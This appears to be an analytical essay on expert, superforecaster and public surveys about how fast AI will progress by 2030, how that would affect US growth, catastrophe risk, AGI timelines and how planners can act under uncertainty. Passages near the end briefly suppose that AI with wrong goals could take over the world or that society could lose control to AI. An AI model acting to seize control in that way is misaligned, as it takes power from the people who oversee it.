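- **Moderate.** AI is an effective collaborator. It can do almost all freelance software jobs of up to five days and replace nearly all of a company's customer service staff, and robotaxis can go anywhere a human driver can.
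- **Rapid.** AI matches or surpasses the best people. It can compress years of research into months or days, write prize-winning novels and run companies as well as highly competent chief executives.

On average, experts gave a 28% probability to slow progress and 23% to rapid progress, which leaves 49% for moderate progress. Superforecasters gave rapid progress 14% on average, and the public gave it 26%.

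None of the three scenarios is a true stall. A commenter on a forum post about the survey objected that even the slow scenario involves a lot of progress, including household robots that make coffee and load dishwashers. The slow scenario is close to the present in software, where METR's estimate had already reached 12-hour tasks by February 2026, although METR's tasks are not typical freelance jobs.

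The scenarios also describe AI's capabilities, and according to the instructions, regulation, social norms or slow integration could keep people from using them. Even if capabilities improve slowly, society could change greatly as adoption spreads, and institutions could remain in place for years despite rapid progress. The 49% is therefore not the probability of an intermediate outcome, and it may not be a probability at all.

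### What the 23% measures

The first version of LEAP's report said that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress. The organisers had actually asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best description of AI progress. As titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, pointed out, there are three different questions here:

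- How likely is rapid progress?
- How likely is it that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice?
- What share of the panel will choose "rapid"?

The probability a forecaster gives an outcome can differ a good deal from the share of a panel they expect to choose it. Suppose a forecaster thinks rapid progress is 20% likely, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% if it does not. The expected share is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 26%. According to titotal, the organisers score answers by squared error, so answering 26% should also earn the best score.

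Under the same assumptions, an answer of 23% implies that the forecaster thinks rapid progress is about 16% likely. If the forecaster instead expects a more divided panel, with 60% choosing "rapid" when it happens and 20% when it does not, the same answer implies a probability of only 7.5%.

The wording could also make a forecast split between the two extremes look moderate. Someone who gives slow and rapid progress 50% each, and moderate progress nothing, might still expect a third of the panel to choose "moderate", because people disagree about what has happened. If so, they would answer the question accurately by putting a third on "moderate".

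Many participants probably overlooked all this and just reported how likely they thought each scenario was. The question was three and a half pages long, nearly all of it describing the scenarios, and one superforecaster admitted misreading it. There is now no way to tell how many participants answered the question as written.

The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its wording, so the report now says that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose "rapid". Its researchers defended the design, saying that they can score a question about the panel in 2030, whereas people may never agree on whether progress was rapid. They also said the error did not affect the report's main findings, and titotal agreed that a problem with one question out of 18 did not invalidate the rest. titotal proposed asking directly for the probability of each scenario and adding separate questions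 about the panel's verdict.

### What economists expect

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) later used much the same scenarios and asked more directly for probabilities, though it still asked how likely a panel of experts would be to judge each scenario the best match. It surveyed 69 economists, 52 people working in the AI industry or AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The economists gave an average of 38.6% to slow progress, 47.4% to moderate and 14.0% to rapid.

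The study's participants also forecast annual US economic growth, both overall and if AI progress by 2030 turned out to be rapid. The table gives each group's median forecast.

| Group | 2025–29, overall | 2025–29, if rapid | 2045–49, overall | 2045–49, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI industry and policy | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
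| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Growth forecasts for moderate AI progress fell between the overall forecasts and those for rapid progress. For economists, that range was 2.5–3.3% in 2025–29. If their median forecasts combine roughly as averages do, their forecast for slow progress must be about 2.2% or less.

Under rapid progress, economists also expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, and the richest tenth of households to hold 80% of all wealth. Karger and colleagues call these shifts large but not unprecedented, because the American economy grew about as fast after the Second World War.

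### Whether rapid progress fits with 3.5% growth

It seems strange that AI could surpass the best human minds by 2030 and two decades later have raised economic growth by only one percentage point. Growing at 3.5% a year instead of 2.5% makes an economy about 21% larger after 20 years.

A simple model shows what this would require. Suppose people want all kinds of work in fixed proportions, and AI does some of it at no cost while workers move to the rest. If AI does a fifth of the work, output can rise by at most 25% (1/0.8 = 1.25), because workers must still do the other four-fifths. Spread over 20 years, that adds 1.1 points to annual growth, close to the economists' figure. If AI does nine-tenths of the work, output can rise tenfold, which adds about 12 points a year over the same period.

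The economists' forecast is consistent with AI taking over roughly a fifth of the economy's work by 2050. The share could be larger if displaced workers stop working instead of moving to other jobs, as the forecast fall in labour-force participation suggests. But the rapid scenario describes AI and robots that can do most office and physical work in 2030, as reliably as professionals and for no more than a professional's salary. For growth to stay near 3.5%, law, custom or the difficulty of reorganising companies would have to keep most of that ability unused for 20 years.

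Narayanan and Kapoor give reasons to expect long delays, but this is a strong prediction about institutions, and it becomes harder to believe if AI can itself do the work of reorganising companies. The study quotes much higher estimates from other researchers. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu put the odds of explosive growth by 2100 at roughly 50% if developers build AI that can broadly replace human labour.

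The economists were also uncertain about growth in the rapid scenario. Their median 10th and 90th percentile forecasts for 2045–49 were 1% and 7%. Superforecasters had similar medians but gave more probability to growth above 10% under rapid progress, even before 2030. The study's pooled forecasts also partly hide this difference, because Karger and colleagues capped growth at 10% so that a few outliers would not dominate. Some AI experts had predicted far more.

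These answers show that a person can expect both rapid AI progress and an intermediate outcome, so the economists' 14% for rapid progress is a poor estimate of how likely they think it is that AI will remake civilisation. Karger and colleagues also found that experts disagreed about the long-run economy mostly because they had different views of what highly capable AI would do to it, rather than of how fast AI would improve. The dispute between Dickens and the defenders of intermediate outcomes is also about the effects of highly capable AI.

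Forecasts of catastrophe show a similar spread of possible harms. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), LEAP's experts gave a median probability of 62% that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. They gave much lower probabilities that AI would cause the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. Their median was 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100 assuming rapid progress by 2030, and 1% and 2% assuming slow progress.

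Those low figures do not rule out other extremes, since a society could be transformed for the better or lose control to AI without mass deaths. The experts also gave a roughly 25% chance that, if progress is rapid, two of the eight largest democracies would become authoritarian by 2040. That would be a major political change, but the states would still exist.

### Forecasters with much earlier dates

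The LEAP experts' dates for AGI are later than those of people who expect an intelligence explosion. The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Together, these figures imply about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 and 40% by 2050.

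Daniel Kokotajlo's dates, as the philosopher Toby Ord reported them in 2026, were far earlier than LEAP's. Kokotajlo gave a 76% chance that AI would be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by early 2037. This is a harder test than LEAP's, so the real gap between the forecasts is wider than the gap between their numbers.

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's group, published an update called "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". An explosion in 2027 would leave little time for an intermediate period before superintelligence, but a single expected date doesn't show how much probability a forecaster gives to later ones. Kokotajlo is known for expecting superintelligence soon, yet his earlier forecast left some probability for decades without it. Its most likely year was 2028 and its median 2030, and it gave a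 10% chance to dates some way beyond 2050.

### Whether individuals believe in the middle

If a panel's average probability for level 8 is 35%, every member may have given it 35%, or 35% of the members may be certain of level 8 and the rest certain of something else. We would need to see the individual answers to know which.

Among experts who answered LEAP's question in both years, the share who thought level 8 the most likely outcome rose from 38% to 53%. Because there were six levels to choose from, each expert in that 53% must have given level 8 at least a sixth of their probability (about 17%). The average therefore cannot come entirely from people who expect opposite extremes.

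Individual forecasts changed more than the averages did. Among experts and superforecasters combined, 15% raised their forecast by more than one level in nine months, and 11% lowered it by more than one level. One level on this scale is the difference between social media and electricity, so about a quarter of the participants changed their forecasts substantially, but many of the changes cancelled out in the averages.

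The economists' forecasts provide stronger evidence. The middle half of the economists gave slow progress a probability of 17% to 60%, moderate progress 32% to 65%, and rapid progress 7% to 20%. About three-quarters therefore gave moderate progress at least 32%, so few can have put almost all their probability on the two extremes. An equal split among three scenarios would give each 33%, so some of the support for the middle may come from the way the study listed the outcomes. The scenarios also concern capability, and moderate capability need not lead to a moderate effect on society.

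LEAP's organisers used another method on questions with numerical answers, such as how many working hours will involve AI. They split the total variation in experts' forecasts into disagreement between experts (51%) and uncertainty within each expert's own forecast (49%). If every expert had been certain of a single number, all of the variation would have come from disagreement.

Uncertainty does not show belief in the middle, because someone split between two extremes is also uncertain. At least one LEAP expert seems to have reasoned a little like this, describing "the ambivalence I feel between competing narratives". One narrative is that people have overhyped AI and the training data will run out, and the other is that people cling to the idea that intelligence is unique to humans while the evidence against it becomes blindingly obvious.

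AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers on the long-run value of advanced AI, using five levels from extremely good to extremely bad. The average response can hide the same kind of split. The surveys also measure how good the outcome is, not how much society changes.

A better test would count the forecasters who give levels 8 and 9 together less than, say, 10%. The individual-level figures above suggest that they are a minority of the experts and economists in these surveys, but do not show that they are wrong. Many people on the panels expect AI to improve more slowly than it recently has, and a forecaster who expects faster progress could reasonably move probability from level 8 to levels 9 and 10.

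### Planning for a wide range of dates

Ord argues that most people should spread their probability for transformative AI over many years rather than commit to short or long timelines. One reason is that well-informed people disagree, and anyone with a narrow range must assume that nearly all the others are mistaken. Another is that forecasters on both sides have wide ranges. Ord's median is 2038 for AI that doubles the pace of science and technology and could take over the world if its goals were wrong. Ord's 80% range runs from three years to a hundred.

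Broad timelines alone do not make intermediate outcomes likely, since the transition could still be short. But Ord's description of a later arrival includes an intermediate world. Ord expects that if transformative AI comes in 2035, AI may already have pushed unemployment above 10%, the public may feel strongly about it, and different companies or countries may lead the field. Plans that depend on today's politicians and companies could then fail, and laws that cannot pass now might become possible.

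Ord draws two warnings for planners from this uncertainty. First, a minister should not simply pick the most convenient credible date, just as a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year should not plan as if it won't. Second, governments cannot wait for the uncertainty to clear, because it probably won't until the change is under way. Ord wants governments to do more to prepare for an early arrival, and he wants people who already work on AI risk to also invest in projects that take years to produce results.

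Ord gives the example of a book that needs about five years to have an effect. If there is a one-in-five chance that transformative AI comes first, the book keeps about 80% of its value. At the same odds, a project that would do 15 units of good after five years has an expected value of 12, which is still more than a project that does 10 units immediately.

The result depends on the forecast. If the chance of transformative AI within five years were 50%, the slower project would be worth 7.5, less than the quicker one. Some people who work on AI risk also think early dates deserve extra attention whatever their probability, because the danger is greater and today's conditions are easier to plan for. Ord partly agrees, since AI safety is likely to be more neglected now than later, and estimates that a project taking five to ten years would still be a person's best option only about half the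 time.
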